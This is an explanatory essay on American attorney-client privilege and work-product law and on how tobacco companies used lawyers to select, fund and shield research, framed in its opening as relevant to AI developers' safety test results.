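# Routing corporate risk research through lawyers: the tobacco record and AI safety evaluations

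## What does legal privilege protect?

A company that fears lawsuits over a product can have its lawyers commission or supervise research into the product's dangers. When an injured customer or a regulator later asks for the results, the company claims legal privilege and withholds them. American tobacco companies did this for decades, most visibly through "special projects" that the industry's lawyers selected. AI developers now hold safety test results that they might try to protect in the same way.

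Whether such a refusal holds up depends on a fairly small body of American law, most of it made by judges. In discovery, a stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) that "either party may compel the other to disgorge whatever facts he has". Two protections limit this duty. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer, made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection, a separate and weaker rule, covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because of actual or expected litigation. People often call both "privilege", but an opponent can sometimes overcome one but not the other.

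### Confidential communications with a lawyer

The classic list of the privilege's elements comes from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. Judge Henry Friendly quoted it in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a decision of the Second Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. The client must seek legal advice of any kind from a professional legal adviser acting in that role, and the communication must relate to that purpose and be made by the client in confidence. No one can then force the client or the lawyer to reveal the communication unless the client waives the protection. The party claiming the privilege normally has to show that these conditions are met. An opponent's need for the communication, however great, does not defeat the claim.

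Wigmore wrote his list as if the client were an individual. A corporation speaks to its lawyers through employees, and for some years courts disagreed about which employees' communications were privileged. The U.S. Supreme Court answered the question in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, found payments to foreign officials. The general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire signed by the chairman to all foreign general and area managers. He and lawyers from an independent firm then interviewed the recipients and about 33 other people. Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments to the authorities, and the Internal Revenue Service then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

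The court of appeals had limited the privilege to a "control group", the senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice. It worried that a wider privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and create a "zone of silence" in the company. The Supreme Court rejected that test because middle-level and lower-level employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened. The Court declined to set a general rule and relied on the facts of the case. Upjohn's employees had communicated with the company's lawyers on their superiors' orders, about matters within their jobs, knowing that the purpose was legal advice, and their answers had been kept confidential. By that reasoning, the privilege can cover a bench scientist's memo to the general counsel as well as the chief executive's.

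*Upjohn* binds federal courts applying federal law. In an injury suit under state law, the state's privilege rules govern even in federal court, and those rules can differ from *Upjohn*. Illinois, for example, kept the control group test.

### Material prepared for a lawsuit

*Hickman* arose from the sinking of a tugboat in the Delaware River in February 1943. Five of its nine crew members drowned. Three days later, the owners and their insurers hired a law firm, and one of its lawyers took signed statements from the four survivors. A representative of one of the dead men sued and demanded copies. Attorney-client privilege did not cover the statements, because the lawyer had taken them from witnesses, not from his client. The U.S. Supreme Court still refused to order their disclosure. It reasoned that if opponents could get a lawyer's files on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing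 would remain unwritten".

In *Hickman v. Taylor*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a party to obtain relevant facts hidden in a lawyer's file if they are essential to preparing its case. Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now contains both the protection for lawyers' files and an exception to it. The rule protects documents and tangible things that a party or its representative prepares "in anticipation of litigation or for trial", and a "representative" can be a consultant or an insurer as well as a lawyer. The other side can still obtain them by showing that it has "substantial need" of them for its case and cannot get their substantial equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A lawyer's own thinking has stronger protection. In *Upjohn*, the Court held that ordinary substantial need was not enough to obtain the interview notes of Gerard Thomas, the company's general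 counsel, because they would have revealed how he evaluated what employees told him.

Protection depends largely on how courts interpret "anticipation". Many courts ask whether the document was created because of expected litigation. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022) summarises that test as protecting a document if no one would have created it in substantially similar form but for the prospect of a lawsuit. A safety study that the company needed anyway, to design the product or to satisfy a regulator, should fail the test. Even if a study passes, a court may order the company to disclose it to an opponent who shows substantial need, particularly if the study was long and costly and an injured plaintiff could not repeat it.

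### Experts who help the lawyer

Lawyers rarely run experiments themselves, so it matters whether privilege covers the people they hire. Kovel was a former tax agent with accounting skills who worked for a firm of tax lawyers. A grand jury was investigating one of the firm's clients, and when Kovel refused to repeat what the client had told him, a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The Second Circuit rejected both the government's argument that the privilege could never cover an accountant and Kovel's argument that it covered everyone on a law firm's staff.

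Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter. A client who speaks only a foreign language can use an interpreter without losing confidentiality, and accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers. The privilege therefore extends to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the client in order to give legal advice. It does not apply if the client wants only accounting services, or wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. Friendly added that lawyers could not create a privilege "simply by placing accountants, scientists or investigators on their payrolls". The record did not show why the client had been talking to Kovel, so the court sent the case back to determine this.

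Later courts have applied the interpreter idea fairly strictly. In *United States v. Ackert*, described in New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Second Circuit Rejects Privilege Claim for Conversation with Investment Banker*, a lawyer for Paramount questioned a banker in order to advise the company. The court refused the privilege because the banker was supplying his own information, not translating what the client had said. McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025) says the privilege is narrower still for a client's own consultants, usually covering only translators or interpreters. A toxicologist who explains an existing study to the general counsel resembles Friendly's accountant, but one who runs a new study is more like the banker. If a lawsuit is anticipated, the lawyers who hired the toxicologist to run a new study would do better to rely on work-product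 protection.

### Mixed purposes

Few corporate documents have a purely legal purpose. A report on a product's hazards may help a lawyer judge the company's liability and help managers decide whether to sell it. Many courts apply the primary-purpose test, under which the privilege covers such a communication only if its main purpose was legal.

The most important variation is the D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, alleged that it had defrauded the government in wartime Iraq and asked for the files of its internal investigation. KBR's law department had overseen the investigation, though non-lawyers conducted many of the interviews. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce the files. He reasoned that KBR would have investigated whether or not it wanted legal advice, because defence regulations required contractors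 to look into such allegations.

In an opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, the appeals court called this a false dichotomy. It said that trying to find the one primary purpose of a document that has two can be "an inherently impossible task". Legal advice only had to be *a* primary purpose, meaning "one of the significant purposes", even where a regulation required the investigation.

The Ninth Circuit took up the question in a dispute over tax papers that a company and its law firm had withheld from a grand jury. The company and the firm argued for a still looser standard, the "because of" test used for work product. The judges refused, warning of "perverse incentives for companies to add layers of lawyers to every business decision". They saw merit in the *Kellogg* wording but did not decide whether to adopt it, noting that it would change the result only in truly close cases, where the legal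 purpose is just as significant as the non-legal one.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, heard argument on January 9, 2023, and dismissed it two weeks later (docket *No. 21-1397*). The order, *In re Grand Jury* (2023), is a single sentence dismissing the case as "improvidently granted", with no reasons. Three years later, the question was still unsettled across the federal courts, according to Stanfel and Yu (2026) in *Navigating Privilege Law Patchwork In Dual-Purpose Comms*.

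Two recent decisions suggest where courts draw the line. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Sixth Circuit Decision on Privilege and Work-Product Protections* (2025) recounts how shareholders suing the utility FirstEnergy sought documents from its internal investigation of a bribery scheme. The Sixth Circuit protected the documents in October 2025, although the company had also used the findings for business decisions. The law-firm commentary *Sixth Circuit Says It Again* quotes the court's test as "simply whether a company seeks legal advice". In May 2026, a Texas federal court denied Dow Chemical such protection. Presnell on Privileges' *Court Rejects Privilege for Employee Review Group Despite In-House Lawyer’s Presence* (2026) reports that an in-house lawyer sat on the group that reviewed employees for discipline and dismissal, but that the group had not received its information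 mainly to get legal advice. FirstEnergy's lawyers were directing an inquiry into an existing legal threat, while Dow's lawyer was taking part in a standing business process. Product testing can resemble either case, depending on when it starts and who would have ordered it anyway.

### Facts, waiver and crime-fraud

A valid claim of privilege protects only what someone told a lawyer, not the underlying facts. An engineer who writes to the general counsel that a valve leaks must still say whether it leaks when asked under oath. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this distinction to answer the worry that privilege would create a zone of silence. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of the employees its lawyers had interviewed, and agents had already questioned about 25 of them. The privilege therefore left the government "in no worse position than if the communications had never taken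 place".

Facts are not privileged, but an opponent may have more trouble obtaining them when lawyers order an experiment than when they conduct interviews. Upjohn's managers knew about the payments before any lawyer wrote to them. A laboratory result does not exist until someone runs the test, and if lawyers order the test, perhaps only they and a hired scientist will know how it came out. Except in exceptional circumstances, Rule 26(b)(4)(D) also bars the other side from questioning an expert whom a party retained for litigation and does not plan to call as a witness.

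A company can also waive protection through its own conduct, usually by showing the document to outsiders. Almost any voluntary disclosure outside the confidential relationship waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose. According to the treatise chapter *The Work-Product Doctrine*, a party generally waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likelier to reach one. Relying on a privileged report in court as proof that the company behaved well can also waive the privilege. Merely mentioning an investigation has carried much less risk since a second ruling for KBR, described in Cadwalader's *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege Again* (2015). The Sixth Circuit likewise rejected broad waiver arguments against FirstEnergy, according to McGuireWoods' *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles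 for High-Stakes Internal Investigations* (2025).

The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud, and some courts extend it to other serious misconduct. The privilege still covers a client's confidential confession to a fraud that has ended, but it doesn't protect a client who uses the lawyer to continue the fraud, even if the lawyer suspects nothing. The trial judge in *In re Grand Jury* applied the exception to some of the disputed papers. How far the exception applies when a company hides research is disputed.

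### How a court checks the claim

Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), a party that withholds privileged documents must describe them in a way that "allows other parties to assess the claim", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*. Parties usually do this with a privilege log, which typically lists each document's date, author, recipients and general subject. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the rules do not strictly require a log, and that since December 1, 2025 the parties have had to discuss at the start of discovery how they will make and describe their privilege claims. The log can matter as much as the documents to anyone looking for hidden research, because it may be the first sign that a study exists.

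If the other side disputes an entry, the judge can read the document privately (in camera review), as the trial judge in the KBR case did before ruling. The Second Circuit held in *Kovel* that a witness who claims privilege may not withhold from the judge the circumstances on which the claim depends.

### One result in three documents

Suppose a chemical company's laboratory finds, in routine testing, that a solvent causes liver tumours in rats. The finding appears in three places.

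The raw laboratory record is not privileged, because no one made it to get legal advice. Sending a copy to the general counsel does not make it privileged. The laboratory's report to the engineers, which recommends a different formula, is a business communication, so the company will probably have to produce it even if a lawyer's name is on the distribution list. The research director's letter asking the general counsel whether the company must now warn its customers is privileged, so the company may withhold it. But the director must still say that the rats developed tumours if asked about it under oath.

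Now suppose that the first injured workers have already sued, and the company's outside counsel orders the rat study to prepare a defence. The laboratory does the same work and records the same tumours, but the company can now argue that even the raw record is work product. To obtain it, the workers' lawyers would have to show substantial need or persuade the judge that the company would have run the study without a lawsuit.

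## How did lawyers choose and pay for tobacco research?

In January 1954 most of the big American cigarette makers ran the advertisement "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). Several researchers had recently reported evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. The companies said they accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee for this purpose, under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" and an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". Ten years later they renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research.

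The first smoking lawsuit against several of the companies followed in March 1954, and they faced such suits continuously through at least 1997. That year Mark Gehan, a lawyer serving as special master for a Minnesota court, heard three days of evidence about disputed documents in the state's case against the industry. His *Report of Special Master* describes two main ways the council funded outside research. Most of the money went to grants that a board of scientists had reviewed. From about 1966 until 1990, the council also paid for special projects, which the companies' lawyers selected and the board never saw.

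### Grants reviewed by scientists

The Scientific Advisory Board began with seven members and grew to 15, drawn from institutions such as Harvard, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. Each member scored every application, and the council's scientific staff followed the resulting ranking closely when making awards. Between 1954 and 1996 the council spent about $282 million on more than 1,500 projects by about 1,100 scientists. It listed them in an annual report. Some grant holders reported links between smoking and lung cancer or emphysema, and the Surgeon General's reports on smoking cited more than 250 of their articles.

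Some of the industry's own scientists had a low opinion of this research. W.W. Bates, Liggett's research director, complained in 1967 that most of the projects had "only a peripheral connection to tobacco use". Gehan weighed such remarks against sworn statements from the council's staff and concluded that the companies had not subverted the board's choice of grants. He left for trial the question of whether the research satisfied each company's legal duty to study its product.

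A March 1977 memo obtained by the Los Angeles Times supports his view of the board. In it, Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that he was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council had funded tests on mice related to the causes of cancer. According to the memo, Edwin Jacob, whose law firm represented the council, had not known about the tests either. That neither man knew suggests that lawyers did not control every grant.

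From 1978 to 1982 the council's lawyers did intervene on one subject, reviewing grant proposals about the effects of nicotine on the central nervous system. In sworn statements, Jacob and a member of the council's staff said that the lawyers' advice concerned antitrust law, which limits what competitors may do together. In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the advisory board, complained that he could not understand the legal advice he was getting and suggested the name "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The companies did have reason to worry about antitrust law when they funded research jointly, and they had consulted the Justice Department about it in 1954. But that worry does not obviously explain why the lawyers singled out nicotine and the brain, the field most likely to produce evidence of addiction.

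### A special project from proposal to publication

In January 1966 John Russell, an outside lawyer, wrote to the president of Lorillard that the industry's lawyers and the council's staff were developing "some sort of a master plan" for research. He divided the work into basic research, "defensive needs" and "adversary needs", such as litigation and hearings in Congress. The council would fund some projects, and others would be funded from accounts held by lawyers. The letter appears in the findings of Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the federal government's racketeering case against the industry. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* quotes those findings at length.

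Two law firms proposed researchers for special projects. Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan, in New York, advised R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and the council. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in Kansas City, took over submitting proposals in 1986. The firms' lawyers wrote to each company's general counsel to ask for approval to fund a named scientist. Brown & Williamson's files contained dozens of these letters. A separate Ad Hoc Committee of in-house lawyers, trial lawyers, and public relations and research staff did the longer-range planning and often managed the projects.

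The general counsel of six companies made the decision: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, Liggett and American Tobacco. They were the main members of the Committee of Counsel, which directed the industry's legal policy on smoking and health. British scientists who visited in 1964 reported that the committee answered directly to the company presidents and that the lawyers were "the most powerful group in the smoking and health situation".

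In a letter of February 9, 1978, William Shinn of Shook, Hardy & Bacon recommended several projects to the companies' lawyers for approval, some to be funded by the council and some from a lawyers' account. He wrote of "the importance of developing witnesses" and reminded them not to keep notes on the subject. The lawyers had agreed at a meeting the month before that anyone who did not answer a letter by a given date would count as consenting.

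The council could pay for a project only if its scientific director found that the project had scientific merit. This was a much weaker test than the advisory board's, because one person judged whether a proposal was acceptable, while the board ranked proposals against each other. Bero and colleagues (1995), in *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, studied internal industry papers and concluded that scientific merit played little part in the selection of outside projects. The weakness of the director's test may reconcile this finding with the merit requirement, since a project that lawyers had chosen for other reasons could still be sound enough to pass.

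The companies paid for special projects through a separate council budget. Kessler found that they contributed about $18.27 million from 1966 through October 1990. Reynolds gave about $6.0 million, Philip Morris $5.8 million, Brown & Williamson $2.6 million, Lorillard $1.6 million, Liggett about $144,000 and American less than $30,000. This breakdown leaves about $2 million of the total unassigned. The council's reviewed research cost roughly 15 times as much as the special projects, though the two figures cover different periods. Papers leaked from Brown & Williamson show that scores of scientists and organisations received special project grants in the 1970s and 1980s.

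Six of the researchers gave sworn statements for the industry. Those whom Gehan quotes said they were completely free to do the work as they saw fit and to publish it or not. Gehan found no evidence of restrictions, except that the companies' lawyers decided whether to fund a project and whether to continue funding it.

After a full trial, Kessler went further and found that the funding gave the companies access to papers and statements before the scientists submitted them to journals or regulators, and "some say" in what the scientists published. One of the six, G.N. Schrauzer, swore that he had never submitted a draft to anyone in the industry. Both accounts could be true, because he was describing only his own project, not the whole programme as Kessler was. Her finding is better evidence of what the companies could do if they wished.

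Published papers acknowledged that the work was a special project of the council. In *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, a New York magistrate judge examined three examples while deciding whether Liggett had to hand over its special project papers to Janet Sackman, a former smoker with cancer. The judge observed that the acknowledgments did not mention litigation or reveal that the advisory board had not approved the work (Boyle, 1996). Gehan thought that only an industry insider would have known how special projects differed from board-approved work, and that other readers would have assumed the supposedly neutral board had sponsored the findings.

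### The lawyers' special accounts

The lawyers also held money outside the council, in numbered "special accounts". The court findings distinguish these accounts from the special projects, though SourceWatch sometimes treats the two as one scheme. The council paid for special projects from its own separate budget and put its name on the results. Law firms ran the special accounts, and the council or the companies reimbursed the firms.

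Special Account No. 3 paid for an office where several doctors analysed medical literature for the industry's lawyers. It did not fund research. From 1969 to 1989, Special Account No. 4 paid the fees and expenses of expert witnesses and consultants, many of them for congressional or regulatory hearings. Jacob's firm ran it until Shook, Hardy & Bacon took over in 1986. Account No. 5 handled larger sums, typically around $400,000. When Boyle asked about the accounts in 1996, Liggett's lawyer said certain lawyers had used No. 4 to prepare the defence of product liability cases.

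Some scientists received money from both sources. Before the racketeering trial, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) that the companies often paid the same scientist through different channels. SourceWatch reproduces from the court file a list of payees from Special Account No. 4, which the industry's lawyers ran, and the list supports the allegation. It includes Sommers, the head of the advisory board, and Schrauzer, Arthur Furst and Rodger Bick, three of the six special project researchers who swore for the industry that they had worked without interference. The list gives no amounts or purposes, and some entries are engineering firms or hearing expenses, so a name on it is not evidence of dishonest science.

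### Rothschild, Seltzer and Sterling

Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University studied genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer. In 1978 he co-wrote a journal article that treated medical advice such as "the complete elimination of cigarettes" as dubious. The council turned him down for a regular grant in 1981, and the industry's lawyers then funded his research as a special project. He later testified for the industry before Congress. He estimated that the funding led to 15 articles and 17 abstracts, including papers in *Cancer* and *The Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, both peer-reviewed.

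Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times in 1994 that there had been "no quid pro quo". That may well be true. The lawyers did not need one, because they could read his opinion of anti-smoking advice in print before they paid him. Research into inherited risk, however careful, was also likely to help a defendant argue that something other than cigarettes had caused a smoker's cancer.

The lawyers also used Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard's public health school, who believed that smoking did not cause heart disease and repeatedly received special project money. In May 1979 he travelled to Australia, where newspapers and television programmes widely reported his view. A lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote to Pepples that colleagues in Australia and New Zealand considered the visit "a great success". Brown & Williamson's files held four newspaper clippings and four television transcripts covering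 the trip.

The largest recorded sum for one recipient went to the firm of another researcher, Theodor Sterling. A list from March 1988 shows six special projects for his firm since July 1981, worth $2,549,111 in total. That is about a seventh of what the tobacco companies paid into the special projects fund in almost 25 years.

Sometimes the industry's allies quoted these scientists without saying who had funded them. In 1980 a group opposing a smoking control measure in California issued a paper in which several special project recipients played down the risks of second-hand smoke. The paper did not disclose their ties to the industry. Kessler found that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity body, also presented recipients as independent researchers when it quoted them in press releases.

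### Three purposes

The best-documented purpose of the projects was to find friendly witnesses. Pepples told his company's chairman in 1978 that they were meant "to find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses" in lawsuits and legislative hearings. Kessler also concluded that this was their main purpose. Lawyers had time to get to know a scientist during a project, and the scientist came away with recent publications to cite under oath.

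The lawyers also wanted other explanations for the high rates of lung cancer and heart disease among smokers, and at least some special projects looked for them. Gehan found no sign that the lawyers ever intended a special project to produce results that might hurt the industry. He wrote that they selected projects "for their favorable prospects". This kind of selection can mislead the public even if no scientist does anything wrong. If lawyers fund 20 honest studies of genes, stress and air pollution and none of tobacco smoke, the published literature will contain more about genes, stress and air pollution than it otherwise would.

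The evidence for a third purpose, keeping unwelcome results from discovery, is much weaker for special projects. SourceWatch says the industry diverted damaging research into these projects to hide it behind privilege. It cites the 1992 opinion in *Haines v. Liggett Group*, which an appeals court later vacated. Gehan saw no evidence in his record that the companies had used special projects to suppress findings, and they had not claimed privilege for the results of any of them. The 123 documents that Liggett withheld from Sackman mostly concerned the selection of research: lawyers' letters about particular projects, minutes and agendas of lawyers' meetings, and papers from executives' meetings.

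The lawyers mostly used privilege to hide how they had chosen the research. Publication was useful to them because a favourable study could help in court or in the press only if people had read it. Because the lawyers chose the research questions, they also had fewer unwelcome results to hide.

The companies' worry about discovery is clearer in the research they avoided doing themselves. In September 1978 Pepples wrote that a responsible cigarette maker needed to know the science but could not take "the risk of having in-house work turn sour". He valued the council's "non-directed and independent" work because research by the company or under its contract "can become the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". He was praising the grants that scientists reviewed, since the company could more easily disown bad news from an outside scientist. For research the company did hold, one of Brown & Williamson's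 lawyers proposed a way in 1979 to bring scientific reports from its British affiliate under attorney-client privilege.

### Was this ordinary litigation work?

The industry had a serious answer to its critics. Any company facing lawsuits may have its lawyers hire scientists, and those lawyers don't have to look for evidence against their client. Cigarette makers had faced lawsuits since 1954 and could expect more. Gary Long of Shook, Hardy & Bacon said in 1994 that the special projects were not secret and that the researchers could publish. In Sackman's case, Liggett argued that the companies had funded the projects on their lawyers' advice, to defend against lawsuits they expected.

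This defence fits much of what the special accounts paid for. Lawyers facing hundreds of medical papers need doctors to read them, and experts who prepare to testify in a particular trial have to be paid. The defence also fits an office that the council ran from 1971 to 1983 to index published medical literature for the companies' trial lawyers. Gehan found nothing misleading or improper in it. In February 1986 lawyers from five firms met at Shook, Hardy & Bacon to assess how expert witnesses on addiction had performed in two recent cases, and many large defendants hold similar meetings.

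Boyle read the 123 documents privately and found no legal advice or litigation strategy in the parts about special projects. The lawyers had been doing scientific, administrative or public relations work that a scientist or an executive could have done. He also noted that trial lawyers normally tightly control an expert's report until the rules require them to disclose it, while special project researchers could publish whenever they liked. The industry already had the special accounts for research tied to actual cases. He ordered Liggett to produce the special project material.

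Rothschild's project is easier to justify as legal work than Seltzer's tour. A company that expects lung cancer suits has a plausible legal reason to pay for research on who is prone to the disease, and the researcher may become a witness. Seltzer's television coverage in Australia had no obvious use in an American lawsuit. But even Rothschild's papers acknowledged a council that had promised the public disinterested science, after that council had refused him a regular grant. If the lawyers had funded him openly as the defendants' chosen expert, they would have had a much stronger argument that the research was for litigation, but his findings would have been less useful as publicity.

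To claim work-product protection, Liggett had to say that the special projects existed to help the companies in court. That was hard to reconcile with the council's stated purpose. In 1994 its chairman, James Glenn, told Congress that the council sought "scientific truth" about tobacco and health. Boyle treated the privilege claim as an implicit admission that the companies had never meant the special projects to produce unbiased reports.

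## How were the tobacco companies' own laboratories put under lawyers?

The lawyers who chose special projects generally wanted outside scientists to publish. Research by a company's own staff was more dangerous in court, because a plaintiff could use it to show what the company knew. David Hardy of Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote to Brown & Williamson's general counsel in 1970 that evidence of "actual knowledge" that smoking was harmful could substantially prove a smoker's case and support punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish wilful or reckless conduct. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) quote the letter in *Decades of Deceit*, their account of suing the industry for Minnesota.

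Hardy was especially worried about Brown & Williamson's British parent, British American Tobacco (BAT). From 1965 to 1978, BAT ran a secret programme of biological research in Germany called Janus. Its experiments confirmed that mice painted with tobacco tar developed tumours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as ‘Deadwood’* (1994). Brown & Williamson helped pay for BAT's biological research, so it could not easily disown the results.

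*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) describes how the company's lawyers responded by trying to control scientists' language, bring documents under privilege and remove "deadwood" from research files. Tobacco companies also avoided or cancelled studies and moved work abroad. Of these methods, only privilege gave them a legal ground for withholding a relevant document that they admitted having. The others left opponents with nothing harmful to find or no idea where to look.

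Hanauer and his co-authors had only some of the company's files. According to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced their series of papers, the documents came from an anonymous source, Congress and a former BAT officer. These are good evidence of what particular lawyers proposed, but weaker evidence of how often anyone acted on the proposals.

### Sending reports to the law department

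J. Kendrick Wells, a corporate counsel at Brown & Williamson, wrote two memos in 1979 proposing that research reports from BAT pass through the law department. The company could then claim that the reports were produced for litigation and were therefore work product. In a memo to Ernest Pepples that November, Wells added that BAT would send its papers "without attempting to distinguish which were and which were not litigation documents". Gehan, the special master in Minnesota, cited this as apparent evidence that lawyers had tried to "create" privileges.

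The company's lawyers had good reason to read BAT's science, but Wells wanted privilege to cover the reports themselves. As Ciresi and his colleagues argued to the Minnesota court, a report on an experiment that BAT's scientists ran to learn about cigarettes did not become privileged just because it was sent to a lawyer.

Leaving the papers unsorted weakened the claim further, because BAT would not have recorded which ones had been prepared for litigation. The plan could still have been useful, because an opponent who saw only a list of papers held by the law department would have had to challenge them without knowing which were laboratory reports.

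Edward Cleary, who directed Minnesota's office for lawyers' professional responsibility, later said the industry's approach let companies withhold bad findings as confidences between lawyer and client and present good ones as the product of scientific inquiry. Wells's memos are strong evidence of an intention to withhold bad findings, because he planned the legal label before the reports arrived. They do not show how many reports were handled this way.

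### Vetting the scientists' words

Hardy's 1970 letter also concerned wording. He cited minutes from a 1969 BAT research conference in Germany, which mentioned "the possibility of distinct adverse health reactions" to smoke, including lung cancer and emphysema. Although this wording was cautious, Hardy worried that jurors would take it at face value. The defence would try to explain such statements at trial, he wrote, but he doubted that the average juror would accept its "subtle distinctions".

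In 1984 Wells, of Brown & Williamson, called it a "difficult" problem that some of BAT's scientists, and some frequently used consultants, thought smoking had been proven to cause disease. That June he wrote in a memo that lawyers should be directly involved in all of BAT's work on smoking and health, "from conception through every step of the activity". Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1* quotes the memo and describes Wells's handwritten changes to a company paper summarising the debate on smoking and health, which in Frontline's view reduced the paper to public relations.

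R.J. Reynolds had considered changing its own scientists' reports much earlier. In a 1969 memo, Murray Senkus, a company scientist, told Max Crohn of the legal department that he foresaw no difficulty in removing reports from the research files if the defence of lawsuits required it. The Los Angeles Times' *1969 Reynolds Memo Urges Removing Files* (1998) describes the memo, in which Senkus also discussed declaring findings "invalidated". Another option was to have the authors "rewrite those sections which appear objectionable", a passage read out at the Minnesota trial and quoted in the Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*. Senkus was offering to help the lawyers, and the company had not yet decided what to do.

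Scott Appleton, a Brown & Williamson scientist who had worked for Reynolds, testified that lawyers could properly advise scientists on how to write reports, especially ambiguous ones. That is reasonable if the lawyer asks for more precision. A chemist who writes "dangerous" when she means "irritating to the skin at high doses" should correct the report. His argument does not justify making a clear finding vaguer, and "objectionable" is an odd word for a section that is merely ambiguous.

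Privilege has a limited role in this kind of editing. A lawyer's comments on a draft may be privileged as legal advice, so an opponent might never see what the lawyer asked the scientist to change. But the editing is meant to produce a final report that the company can safely hand over, so if the editing works, the company doesn't need to claim privilege for the report.

### Studies that the companies avoided

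By 1986 Wells was trying to reduce the amount of research that reached Brown & Williamson. That February he wrote that he had asked the company's scientists and engineers to request status reports only on the most vital BAT projects. The company would receive about half a page twice a year on each project it still wished to follow. Wells thought even these summaries could contain harmful information or serve as "road maps for a plaintiff's lawyer".

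BAT's Project 430 was apparently going to examine how smoke particles stay in the lungs and airways. Wells noted that a plaintiff could use such data. His memo ended with a list of "excluded projects", which Frontline interprets as research that the company would claim not to know about. Frontline inferred this from the list, but Wells's instructions about status reports make the inference plausible. BAT could still carry out the studies, but the American company that sold the cigarettes would learn less from them.

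Other companies had an understanding not to do some kinds of research themselves. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, mentioned a "gentlemans agreement" against biological experiments in the companies' own laboratories, and said some competitors seemed to be breaking it. A BAT scientist, D.G. Felton, wrote in 1970 that Philip Morris's president, Joseph Cullman, had complained to his counterpart at Reynolds after learning of such work there. Reynolds then suddenly reorganised its research and closed its biological section. Felton worked for neither company, so his account of the conversation is second-hand. He described company presidents, not lawyers, making the decisions.

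In April 1980 Robert Seligman, a research executive at Philip Morris, sent Lorillard a list of possible subjects for industry research and another of subjects to avoid. The second list included new tests for substances that cause cancer and any attempt "to relate human disease to smoking". Gehan included this letter and Wakeham's memo in the plaintiffs' evidence that the industry had suppressed internal research. Avoiding a study leaves no results to disclose, so neither scheme required privilege.

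### The "deadwood" memo

Janus had already produced results, so Wells also had to deal with existing reports. On January 17, 1985, he wrote up a conversation with Earl Kohnhorst, Brown & Williamson's vice president for research, development and engineering. Wells had marked some reports on behavioural and biological studies with an X as "deadwood", and he wrote that the Janus studies should be treated the same way. He suggested that Kohnhorst's staff pull the marked documents, box them and put them in the basement. The company would then consider shipping them to BAT in England. Kohnhorst was to tell his staff that they were clearing out deadwood and that no one should make "any notes, memos or lists", as quoted in Frontline's *Act III, Scene 2*.

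Companies may lawfully discard old papers, but three details of Wells's memo, titled "Document Retention", are hard to explain as routine disposal. A lawyer, not the head of research, decided which scientific reports were useless. The company was considering the cost of sending supposedly useless papers across the Atlantic. Staff were not to record what they had removed. Stephen Bundy, who taught legal ethics at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company would have had no reason to keep papers that were really useless.

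The ban on lists also made this plan different from a claim of privilege, because a company claiming privilege still has to describe what it is withholding. Wells wanted no record that would make such a description possible. In New Jersey, where Brown & Williamson faced injury claims, it was a crime for anyone to conceal or remove a document to keep it out of a case they believed was pending or about to begin.

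England offered little legal protection either. Ciresi and colleagues quote a 1984 ruling by a federal court in New York that a company could not shield crucial documents from discovery "merely by storing them with its affiliate abroad". The likely benefit of shipping the boxes was that plaintiffs' lawyers would not know to ask for them.

It is not known whether anyone shipped the documents. Kohnhorst and Wells declined to comment in 1994, and the company would not say whether it had taken the advice. The Los Angeles Times reached the lawyers who had filed 49 of the 50 liability claims brought against Brown & Williamson in the 1980s. It concluded from interviews and court records that none of them had obtained significant discovery from the company before the cases ended. This does not prove that the plan went ahead, because the company fought even routine requests, objecting in one case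 that the phrase "the health consequences of cigarette smoking" was unintelligible.

### Philip Morris in Cologne and Richmond

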